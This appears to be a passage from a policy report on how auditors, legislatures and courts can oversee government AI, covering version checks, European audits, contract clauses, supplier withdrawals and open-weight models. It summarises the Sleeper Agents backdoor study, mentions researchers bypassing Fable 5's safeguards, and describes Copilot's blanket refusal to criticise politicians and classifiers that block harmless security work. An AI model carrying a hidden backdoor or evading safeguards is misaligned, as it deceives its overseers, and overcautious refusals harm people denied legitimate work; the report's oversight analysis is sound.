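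A mismatch may be unintentional. A vendor may give the auditor its newest version while the agency is still using an older one, or an operator may compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave a measurably different pattern of answers.

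The instructions, cut-off scores and benefits manual have to match as well, because the agency can change any of them without touching the model.

One safeguard is a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the system's files. If anyone alters a file, the hash changes. But the vendor normally calculates it, so the auditor has to watch or trust the vendor. The hash has to cover the system's instructions and settings as well as its weights.

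Auditors could check more independently whether the test system is the one that made the agency's decisions by replaying old cases. They might take 500 decisions from the agency's logs and run each file through the test system several times to see how much its results normally vary. If the results differed from the logged decisions much more often than they differed from each other, a different system probably made those decisions. This only works if the logs are complete and unedited.

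### What did twelve European audit offices find?

In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve members of the European association of supreme audit institutions compared how ready their governments were for AI. Israel's audit office led the project, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The other offices were from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. They voted on nine topics, including regulation, information security and staff skills, and turned these into more than 92 questions. Some offices could not get answers to every question, so many of the percentages cover only six to eleven countries.

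Six of the eight governments that answered had guidance on problems such as bias and privacy, but only two of nine required developers to audit a system for bias before deploying it. All the governments had a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, although only half had published guidelines.

Seven of the nine governments said that AI had made them more productive, but only 44% had a way to monitor and evaluate their AI projects. Of the six that listed the measures they used, five measured productivity, workload or use of resources, and only two measured accuracy or other aspects of the model's performance. Auditors might find that the other four have never calculated how often their models are wrong.

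Every government that answered used outside companies for cloud services or computing. Of the nine that described how they developed language tools, five relied on an outside provider, three shared the work with a provider, and one did it alone. EUROSAI recommended that, before expanding such projects, governments make clear who is responsible for updates, documentation and monitoring.

The documentation had large gaps. Half the governments had never surveyed AI use across their ministries. In Estonia, the justice ministry's list contained 130 AI systems, but it didn't cover recent developments, and experts thought many entries weren't AI. The national audit office's own survey found about 30 systems, most still in testing, in the organisations that replied. EUROSAI also found that few data-sharing policies emphasised traceability, the ability to work out later who used which data and for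 what. It warned that this makes it harder to diagnose failures and hold ministries and suppliers responsible.

The comparison is based on a questionnaire about readiness, which can show whether governments have rules and records but not whether their systems make good decisions. Some of the figures may also be low because officials didn't mention everything their governments do. For example, only one government in six listed human oversight as a way of handling ethical risks.

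### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It checked who was responsible for each algorithm, how good the model and data were, whether the agency protected privacy, and whether ordinary IT controls, such as limits on who could log in, were working. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

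The police used an algorithm to predict where and when incidents were likely, but had not checked it for bias. Two other bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with suppliers who was responsible for what. One of these, the national office for identity data, could not independently check the quality of an algorithm that assessed passport photographs. The auditors could find these faults by asking who was checking the algorithm and whether anyone could produce the evidence, without understanding every calculation.

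The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, partly in response to an earlier scandal over childcare benefits. Two years after its first audit of government algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. Only 5% of them were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they were using. The register was voluntary for most systems, so agencies could ignore it with few consequences. The Court could still show how incomplete the register was because it asked agencies directly instead of relying on what they had chosen to publish.

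### A benefits system under Caputo's reforms

Caputo wants American law to make agencies collect much of this evidence before anyone asks for it. A hypothetical housing agency that decides 200,000 claims for rent support a year shows how his three reforms would fit together. It buys a language model that reads each file and recommends approval or rejection, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

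Before relying on the model, the agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the administrative record. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring plan and change log. It would also list the officials responsible and what the vendor had refused to disclose, and why. A system that only sorted incoming mail would need much less paperwork.

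Suppose the agency tests the model on 5,000 past claims and finds that it is correct on 96% of them, but on only 89% of those from seasonal workers, whose incomes vary during the year. The dossier must include both figures and explain what the agency will do about the difference. The agency must also explain any value judgments, such as how many wrong rejections it will accept to prevent one wrong payment, because it could otherwise present a political decision as a technical setting.

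The dossier should also show whether the caseworkers are making the decisions themselves. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when their job is to question it. Caputo suggests tracking how often officials overrule the system and how quickly they approve its recommendations. If the housing agency's caseworkers accept 99.9% of the model's recommendations and spend 20 seconds on each file, the model is in effect making the decisions.

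Eight months later, the vendor replaces the model. The overall approval rate stays at 70%, but the rate for seasonal workers, who make 10% of the claims, falls from 70% to 50%. As a result, 4,000 more of their claims are rejected each year. The overall rate doesn't show this because the rate for everyone else has risen to about 72%.

Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" should catch this kind of update. He would have agencies look for changes in overall results, the factors that drive them, the effects on particular groups and the model's basic design. The housing agency would have to update its dossier, announce the change and explain the expected effects. If the new model in practice applied a different rule about irregular income, the agency would have to follow the normal legal process for amending a rule. Minor updates would be exempt, because agencies would stop improving their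 systems if every adjustment needed a public notice.

A seasonal worker whose claim was rejected then sues. Asking the agency to explain the decision may not reveal the real cause, because a language model can write a convincing explanation unrelated to it. Under Caputo's third reform, "deference to audit", the judge would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the system against established standards and had someone independent verify this. If so, the judge would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. The worker could still win by pointing to the 50% approval rate in the dossier, but not just by arguing that AI is unreliable. If the agency hadn't tested the new model, the judge would be more sceptical from the start.

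The judge would also have to choose a remedy. Cancelling all the decisions made since the update would leave many people who had rightly received support waiting for new ones. The judge could instead order the agency to fix the model and reconsider the seasonal workers' claims.

All of this depends on someone noticing the update. If the vendor replaced the model without telling the agency, nobody would log the update. The agency could catch such changes by running the same few thousand test claims every week, including many from seasonal workers, and looking for sudden shifts in the results.

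It also matters who does the auditing. Caputo suggests combining audit units inside agencies, outside auditors such as GAO and inspectors general, and a central reviewer for the systems that affect people most. He thinks the central reviewer could sit in the White House budget office. If that office both set the standards and decided who had met them, judges would be deferring to the executive's opinion of its own systems. The presumption in the agency's favour is much easier to defend if the check comes from an auditor that the executive doesn't control.

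### What do government contracts give auditors?

A contract can settle many of these questions before an agency starts using a system. GSA's March draft would have given the government strong rights, requiring vendors to provide documents on request about how their systems made decisions, how they had tested them for bias and what limitations they knew of. A system that searched documents or worked in several steps would have had to summarise those steps and identify its sources. Such summaries would give an auditor useful leads but wouldn't prove why the model reached its answer.

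The draft also let the government run its own automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and required vendors to supply the tools. This would largely keep the government from testing the wrong system.

But the draft gave these rights to "the Government", meaning any body entitled to buy through GSA. That might include GAO, but the draft didn't mention outside auditors, inspectors general or courts. An agency that didn't want to know about its system's faults could choose not to run the tests. The draft also barred the government from disclosing vendors' confidential documents unless a specific law required it. GAO's legal right to agency records should count as such a law, but a journalist or an opposition legislator might find the documents much harder to get.

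Vendors won several concessions in the June draft. It exempted them from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, which would have ruled out most white-box audits unless the vendor agreed to one. The draft would also have helped auditors. Letson and colleagues explain that vendors would have had to give 30 days' notice before planned material changes, such as replacing a model, and describe how they had evaluated the change.

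GSA issued the final clause in the autumn as a policy it can use before making a formal rule, and the clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government keeps the right to run automated tests and can suspend use of a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the system less accurate.

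In the invented rent-support case, that duty might not have helped, because the vendor would have needed to know that its new model treated seasonal workers worse, and only the agency could see the decisions for each group. An auditor could compare the two models' results, but the notice goes to the government customer, not the auditor.

The clause also generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses internally, as long as the contractor doesn't deliver the tool to the government or give officials access to it. If a consultant used a language model to help write a regulation, the agency might have no right under the clause to test the model or see the prompts. However, a contracting officer can choose to include some of the consultant's uses.

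Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for protecting data, but it limits auditors, because a company that trained a model and left another to host it may have no duty to explain the training to the government. The main contractor must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the contractor must provide documentation and technical help where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. Neither duty guarantees that anyone can answer questions about the training data.

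A short addition would make the clause much more useful for oversight. It could give any auditor legally entitled to examine the agency the same rights as the agency to test the system, read the logs and receive notices of changes. It could also require the vendor to keep the logs for a set period after the contract ends. GAO could then use its subpoena power over contractors to enforce the term, even if the agency did not cooperate.

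### Are secrecy, security and cost good reasons to refuse?

Vendors have a real interest in secrecy, because a rival could copy a model from its weights or learn a good deal from its training methods. But an auditor can often do without these and use the instructions, settings, logs and test results, which belong to the agency or describe its decisions. An agency shouldn't be able to withhold a one-sentence prompt by citing the vendor's trade secrets.

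An auditor that does need the weights can examine them without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the developer's site or run their tests through a secure connection. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the vendor to show confidential material to the court and the other side's experts without making it public. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights. That rule is reasonable for benefits or immigration, since an agency can choose a different vendor or go back to caseworkers. It is harder to apply to intelligence work, where the agency itself may insist on secrecy.

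Security is a better reason for agencies to withhold information from the public than from an auditor. If criminals learned that a tax office's fraud model looks for round invoice amounts, they would alter the amounts slightly. The auditor can examine the model and leave that detail out of its report. Logs are more sensitive, because they contain personal data and can reveal what an agency is working on. The final GSA clause uses the term "government usage context" for records of AI use that reveal how the government works. These are the records an overseer most needs to read, though vendors shouldn't exploit them. An auditor could reduce the risk by examining them on the agency's own systems and taking away only its results.

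Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a vendor that knows them can train its model to answer them well without improving it in other ways. The March draft dealt with this by letting the government keep its tests and methods confidential.

Staffing is the hardest objection to answer, because governments struggle to hire people who can audit AI. All the governments that answered EUROSAI's question reported a shortage of AI experts. If a thorough audit took 1,000 hours, auditing each of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 US inventory once would occupy about 250 people, equivalent to 7% of GAO's staff, for a year. They would have to repeat an audit whenever an agency made a material change to the system.

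Auditors will therefore have to be selective. They could check the paperwork for every high-impact system, replay a few hundred cases from systems with suspicious results, and save white-box audits for the few where simpler tests leave serious doubt. The paperwork may burden smaller vendors, and some may stop bidding for government work, so it makes sense to require less of it where a mistake would do little harm.

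Much of the cost, however, is for records that an agency needs even if it is never audited. An agency that doesn't record which version of a model it is using can't work out why rejections rose in June or which claimants it needs to contact.

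## Do open-weight models make overseers more independent?

An overseer that uses a commercial AI model depends on the company that runs it, just as an agency does. The company decides what the model will refuse to do and can change or withdraw it. It usually sells to the executive as well. An overseer can run an open-weight model on its own machines, which can free it from much of this dependence. But running such a model well takes money and skilled staff, and the executive can download it too.

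### What the supplier decides

House officials saw Copilot as a secure way to keep congressional work inside a single system. Copilot has a built-in refusal to criticise politicians or parties. When one staff member used it, it replied that it couldn't write anything that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The refusal applies to both parties, and staff can probably avoid it by asking for facts, such as every difference between a cabinet secretary's testimony and the department's records. They can also switch to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. But oversight reports often have to criticise named officials, so a tool that won't help with that is an odd choice for a legislature.

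Filters on security work could be a bigger problem for auditors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company screens requests to its Fable 5 model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous uses. It deliberately set them to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, and it sends blocked requests to an older model. The aim is reasonable, since an answer that helps a defender may also help an attacker. But GAO audits agencies' cybersecurity, and an auditor who asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in a payment system's code might get the older model's answer instead.

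The two chambers of Congress also approve different tools. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation says that the House allows Claude and the Senate doesn't. A Senate memo published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* suggests using Copilot for routine work, including research and analysis. In a joint investigation of an agency, Senate staff couldn't rerun an analysis that House staff had done with Claude.

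Confidential material is even harder to use with a supplier's model. House guidance forbids staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot, yet legislators often learn of an agency's failures from constituents' letters. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. If a committee used Fable to plan an inquiry, its questions would stay on the company's systems during that time.

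The suppliers also want to sell to the executive. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the list of products that federal agencies can easily buy. The risk of losing these sales could discourage a company from helping overseers, but the executive's power to stop a company from selling a model matters much more. The sales are small for the largest companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts Anthropic's Defense Department contract at up to $200 million, less than half of one percent of the $47 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in May 2026.

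### The February order

In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1 (GSA 2025). Courts and legislators could thus get Claude cheaply through a deal that an executive agency negotiated.

The deal lasted about six months. On 27 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA ended the agreement because of that order, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The order was addressed to agencies, so Congress and the courts could presumably still buy Claude elsewhere, but they lost the $1 offer because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

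A federal judge in California paused the president's order on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products with a brief announcement, just as it had removed them. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour covered only one of the Pentagon's two "supply chain risk" designations. A federal appeals court upheld the other in September, so the Defense Department can keep Anthropic's products off its systems.

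### The June withdrawal

The executive went much further in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity organisations. A Commerce Department letter on 12 June barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

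The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. The two sides reached an agreement after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

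Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time a government had used American export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department could impose the restriction by letter, without public notice or consultation. He found the legal authority plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, because the export rules cover the "release" of technology and someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June with a similar argument. These legal doubts did not keep the models available in the meantime.

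Any overseer using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else. Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the Congressional Research Service's account mentions an audit office, legislature, court or newsroom that lost access. Some House staff may have been affected, since the House allows the use of Claude. The harm was probably small, because the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

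Overseers outside the United States have more reason to worry about losing access to American models. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, GAO could have kept using Fable 5 while a British or Brazilian audit office lost it. The US government is unlikely to cut off a foreign audit office in retaliation for a report, because that office doesn't audit it. But the office would also have little influence over a decision to withdraw access. The Congressional Research Service notes that the withdrawal reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology.

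### A licence to release a model

The unpublished framework that Protect Democracy sued over comes from a presidential order issued on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner predicts that companies will treat government requests to limit a model's release as orders now that they have seen what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration approved the general release in July.

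The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a frequent critic of President Trump. One restricted launch also doesn't prove that every company will comply. But Conner's main worry applies to any administration that can influence the list of early users. In his example, the Republican National Committee gets a new model before an election and the Democratic National Committee doesn't. An administration could also leave its auditors off the list, and if the list was secret, the auditors might never find out.

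Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that happens, and perhaps to give itself the power to reverse the decision.

Buying from several companies gives an overseer some protection. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could turn to OpenAI or Google. This works well if one supplier fails or has a dispute with the government, but less well if the government can pressure all of them.

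### Running the model in-house

An overseer that downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer, even on a machine with no internet connection. The developer can't switch off that copy, even if someone asks it to. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that developers also lose control over people who use published weights to do harm.

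Overseers that run an open-weight model on their own computers can keep evidence in the building. This matters most to journalists with leaked documents. If a reporter pastes a leaked file into a commercial chatbot, investigators looking for the source might demand the company's records. Running the model on an offline laptop leaves no such records with anyone else. House staff could also use a locally run model on constituents' letters, although the House would first have to change its guidance.

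Open-weight models also make results easier to reproduce. A supplier may update a hosted model without much notice, and services that offer the same open-weight model don't always give the same pattern of answers. An audit office with its own copy can keep the exact version it used for a report and run the same files through it again if the audited agency disputes a finding two years later. The answers may still vary a little, because language models normally choose words partly at random and small differences between computers can affect the result. The office can remove most of this variation by fixing the settings and keeping the software unchanged.

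The overseer can also change what the model refuses to do. A hosted model may be trained to decline certain requests and also have separate classifiers that screen them. An overseer that downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to answer more questions. An auditor could use this to examine security flaws. The overseer then has to prevent misuse by its own staff, and a non-partisan audit office may decide that it wants a rule like Copilot's after all.

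Somebody still has to run the server for an open-weight model. If a legislature's central technology office ran it, opposition members might worry that the majority could see what they were investigating. They would be safer if each committee's majority and minority staff had separate accounts and the office couldn't read their questions.

### What would it cost an audit office?

A column in Government Technology describes a typical set-up for auditors who want to search millions of log entries with a small open-source language model. The software has no licence fee, and one server with a graphics processor costs $8,000 to $15,000 and can support five to ten auditors at once. Two or three auditors first test it on a single log for a month or two, and full use typically follows within six months.

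The server is likely to be a small part of the total cost. The table shows a year's costs for an office with ten auditors, assuming that the most expensive server lasts three years and uses one kilowatt around the clock at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that a technician costing $100 an hour looks after it one day a week.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Server | $5,000 |
| Electricity | about $1,300 |
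| Technician | about $41,600 |
| Total | about $47,900 |

That is nearly $4,800 per auditor. A commercial subscription at, say, $30 a month would cost $360 a year, so this office would pay about 13 times as much for its independence. A larger office could spread the technician's time over more auditors, and several small ones could share a server if they trusted each other with the evidence.

If a model on the office's own server takes two seconds to read a contract, it will take 23 days to read a million. A commercial supplier can spread the same work over many machines and finish in hours, which could decide whether the results are ready for a hearing next week. But the office pays almost nothing extra to run the job again on its own server with a better question.

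As with commercial models, checking false alarms could cost far more than running the model. The column reports that early users' small models were 70% to 80% accurate on fraud before any further training. If this means that a model wrongly flags 20% of honest transactions, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms per million. At 15 minutes each, checking them would occupy nearly 30 people for a year. An office might do better to use such a model only to rank transactions, and check the few hundred most suspicious.

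A newsroom can start with a good laptop. The programmer Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. A model that size takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Compressing it to four bits reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory, though compression usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A reporter could use it to search a few thousand leaked emails overnight.

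### Weaker models from China

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, and those a small office can afford to run are weaker still. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Running it requires a server with several expensive processors, so an overseer may be unable to use it even though it is free to download.

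The gap matters more for some tasks than others. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 had done nothing special, but other companies can repeat the test. An overseer may also be able to find duplicate invoices with a modest model, but would want the best model available to find the weakest step in a 200-page economic analysis.

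Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which creates political problems for overseers elsewhere. In February 2025 Australia ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems. An order that broad might stop an audit office from running DeepSeek's weights even on an offline computer that could not send data to China. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities by sending the models huge numbers of questions. If the US government acted against models built this way, American overseers might have to stop using them.

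An agency could also use a model's origin to attack an unwelcome report. Auditors can guard against this by basing every finding on records a person has checked, so that the finding holds no matter which software found the records. They can also choose an American or European model, such as Google's Gemma or one from the French company Mistral, though it may be weaker.

Downloaded weights can contain hidden faults, whichever country they come from. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. If a model worked normally except when a document mentioned a particular company, for example, an auditor's ordinary tests would miss the fault unless they happened to include a document that mentioned that company.

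Keeping the model offline prevents it from sending evidence to anyone, but it can still give misleading answers. An audit office could run important searches through two models from unrelated developers and investigate any differences in the results. It could also hide known problems among the real files and check whether the models find them. Closed models can have hidden faults too, and outside researchers are more likely to find such faults when they can examine a model's weights.

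### Could the executive take open-weight models away?

Published weights are much harder to withdraw than a hosted service, because thousands of people may have copies and, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models. Whether the Constitution protects weights as speech is an open question, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

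The executive has a better chance of restricting a model before its weights are published. Access to unpublished weights probably counts as a release under the export rules, so the Commerce Department would have a firmer basis for acting than it had against Fable 5's users. It could also ask a company to keep a model closed, as it asked OpenAI to delay one. Overseers would still have the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind newer models each year.

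Hosted models may become easier to switch off. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled American technology over the internet. If it became law, the Commerce Department would no longer need to argue that using a model counts as a release of that technology. American overseers could also lose access if a company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

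Audit offices outside the United States also need processors, most of which American companies design. Before 2026, the US government used export controls on AI almost entirely to restrict chips. A Biden-era rule would have capped the number of chips many countries could buy, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. A foreign audit office that already has its server is fairly safe from new restrictions, but one that plans to buy more servers each year still depends on US export policy.

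### What overseers have chosen so far

GAO has taken steps towards having its own language model. MeriTalk describes GAO's Project Galileo as "the agency's own large language model", which could mean a downloaded model on GAO's servers or a commercial one that GAO has adapted. According to New Space Economy, GAO told Congress in 2024 that it had begun to deploy a language model supplemented with its own information and security. The prototype was meant to summarise past reports, help editors and search congressional documents for work that GAO must do. GAO's AI tool for staff, which appears to be the same project, was still a late-stage prototype when New Space Economy described it.

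GAO relies on contracts to protect its data when it uses commercial models. These contracts may give it a remedy if a supplier mishandles its evidence, but they can't stop the Commerce Department from ordering the supplier to withdraw a model.

KDZ, an Austrian centre for research on public administration, describes a municipal comptroller general's office that decided to buy a commercial AI tool. The office tested AI for a year on publicly available documents only, and is now preparing to invite bids for a tool that would check the city's internal records and let auditors overrule the results. The tests could show whether AI can read a typical public document, but the harder cases may be in the internal files. With an in-house model, the office might have been able to test AI on those files before committing to a supplier.

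Lack of expertise may explain why an office would rather buy AI tools. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026), a study for the OECD, found that scattered data and limited technical skills were among the main obstacles for audit institutions. It recommends building up institutions' capacity to develop their own tools. An open-weight model doesn't organize an office's data, and it requires more technical skill than a subscription.

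### Who benefits more?

Open-weight models give neither overseers nor the executive an analytical advantage, because both can run the same ones. An executive agency could use one to draft rules faster, or to avoid leaving its prompts in a supplier's logs, which an auditor might subpoena.

Open-weight models help overseers more than executives in one respect. The executive can cut off an overseer's supplier, as the events of February and June showed, but GAO can't order a company to stop serving the White House. Overseers benefit more from secure access because they are more likely to lose access without it. But secure access only protects work that an overseer already has the data and staff to do.

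The executive may also have stronger models than its overseers. Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to some of its most capable models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. This access is for testing, mostly by security specialists, and doesn't mean that other departments can use unreleased models for ordinary work such as writing housing rules. Many agencies take so long to approve new software that an auditor could download a better model than the one they are using. The executive's advantage is likely to be largest in intelligence and cybersecurity, where overseers already find it hardest to get information.

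Most overseers will probably want both commercial and open-weight models. They could use the best commercial models on public documents and keep an open-weight model for confidential evidence, and as a backup in case a supplier becomes unavailable. To test the backup, an audit office could use it to repeat one finished audit each year and compare the errors, hours and costs with those of its commercial model. If the office published the results, smaller offices could judge whether it was worth paying a technician to run an open-weight model.

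## Can government AI be designed to report to its overseers?

An audit office that runs its own AI model still depends on agencies to hand over records, and a judge still depends on them to obey court orders. Governments could reduce this dependence by building oversight into the AI systems that agencies use. A system might send evidence to overseers, carry out court orders or refuse illegal instructions without waiting for an official to cooperate.

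Little of this exists yet. Brazil's benefits agency carries out some court orders automatically, though this doesn't require advanced AI. AI companies already instruct their models to follow the law, and researchers have tested how well models answer legal questions. The other designs are proposals, most of which O'Keefe and colleagues pose as research questions.

### A benefits system that ignores a court

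Suppose a disability agency uses an AI agent to check claimants' files and stop payments to people who no longer qualify. It cuts off 200 people every working day. A court rules that the agency has given them no fair chance to respond, and orders it to stop the cutoffs until it has held hearings. A senior manager tells the AI agent to carry on. Most people find out only when their next monthly payment doesn't arrive. By then, 20 working days after the order, another 4,000 people have lost their benefits.

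O'Keefe and colleagues raise five designs that might help, but don't settle who would control them. The table shows a likely arrangement in the United States.

| Design | Who would write the rule | Who could switch it off | What the overseer would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reports to a committee | Congress | The agency or its contractor | Counts, dates and stated reasons |
| Automatic compliance with subpoenas | Congress sets the procedure; a committee writes each subpoena | The agency | Documents and logs |
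| Automatic compliance with court orders | Congress sets the procedure; a judge writes each order | The agency, at the risk of contempt | Confirmation that the system has obeyed |
| Reports of suspected illegality | Congress sets the threshold; the developer builds the alert | The agency or the developer | An alert and the instruction that caused it |
| An AI auditor that protects secrets | Congress and the agency, after negotiation | The agency, by withholding data | An answer without the documents behind it |

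The agency can switch off all five because it controls the computers or the data. Congress can punish officials who do so, and overseers can set up ways to detect it, but neither can physically keep a system running.

### Live reports and automatic subpoenas

With live reports, the disability agency's system would send a congressional committee the date of each termination and the reason for it. Committee staff could see within a day or two that the agency was still cutting off 200 people a day. They couldn't restore anyone's payments, but they could question the agency's head or alert the claimants' lawyers.

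Someone has to monitor the feeds, though, and committees couldn't follow a separate one from each of the government's hundreds of high-impact AI uses. They would need software to pick out unusual changes. The manager could also reduce the reported number of terminations to zero by relabeling them "suspensions". Congress should therefore ask for figures that are hard to relabel, such as how many people received a payment last month but not this month.

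Agencies may complain about the cost of reporting. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest that some rules for AI companies should take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap enough. Congress could phase in reporting requirements for agencies the same way, starting with the figures their systems already record.

Live reports would show that the agency was ignoring the court, but not who was responsible. To find out, the committee could subpoena the agent's instructions. An automatic system would verify the subpoena, search its records and send the matching ones the same day, perhaps including the manager's message.

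When an agency refuses a subpoena, Congress now has to try to enforce it. If the agency's AI system sent subpoenaed records by default, the agency would have to ask a judge to stop it. A broad subpoena might include thousands of medical files or confidential legal advice. The system could send its instructions and decision logs at once, withhold the medical and legal files, and give the committee a list of what it withheld.

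### Brazil's automatic court orders

Brazil already has a working system for simple court orders. *Prevjud* (2025), a presentation by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), describes a service that connects courts to INSS, the national social security agency. Judges can look up a person's benefits, medical assessments and contributions in real time and send orders electronically. The service also automates the granting of disability benefits and a welfare allowance for elderly and disabled people.

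Alessandro Stefanutto, then head of INSS, said the first automated sickness benefit came through one minute after the ruling, according to Portal Onda Sul, a regional news site. The court's file showed the result within four minutes.

A CNJ (2024) resolution requires courts that hear benefits cases to use the service. Judges who order INSS to start, restore or end a benefit must fill in a summary with fixed fields. The summary makes automatic compliance much easier, because the software doesn't have to interpret a long judgment. The CNJ amended the resolution in March 2026 but kept both requirements.

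The order in the invented case is harder to automate because it covers thousands of unnamed people and depends on what counts as a fair hearing. The judge could separate out the simple part and tell the system to stop all terminations and restore payments to everyone it had cut off since the ruling. With a link like Brazil's, that could happen within minutes, while lawyers were still arguing about the hearings. If an appeal court later suspended the order, the system would need to apply that decision just as quickly.

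INSS helped set up the link under a 2019 partnership with the council. Its experience shows that automatic compliance is practical when an agency cooperates, but it doesn't show how automatic compliance would work if a government wanted to disobey.

### Should AI report suspected lawbreaking?

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report wrongdoing to Congress, as human whistleblowers sometimes do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends automatic alerts to congressional committees or to a body like the US court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. It also recommends that Congress require full logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records, so that investigators can check them. Contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping such data.

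In the invented case, an alert could reach a committee on the day the manager told the agent to ignore the court. But false alerts could overwhelm the committee. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year, of which 100 are illegal. A detector that catches 90 of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send almost 10,000 false alerts. If the detector checked only the 500 instructions that officials gave the system that year, the same 1% error rate would produce about five false alerts.

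Checking instructions would also catch the manager's message before the system acted on it 4,000 times. But these checks would miss unlawful decisions that nobody had ordered, so auditors would still need to sample individual cases.

Even five false reports could harm innocent officials. An inspector general could examine each report first, and the system would automatically send it to Congress after a week. That would leave time to correct obvious mistakes without letting the agency withhold the report.

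Officials might respond by keeping sensitive instructions away from the AI. A manager could ask staff to cut people off by hand, but would then need enough staff willing to defy a court.

### An auditor that keeps secrets

The least ambitious proposal in O'Keefe and colleagues' list is an AI auditor that examines sensitive records without revealing them. The auditor would run inside the agency's secure system and answer a committee's questions. In the invented case, the committee could ask how many people had lost benefits since the order and whether an official had told the agent to continue. The auditor would answer 4,000 and yes, without showing the committee names or medical records.

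Such an auditor would be more useful for intelligence work, where secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that AI can weaken another check on national security officials, the tensions between agencies.

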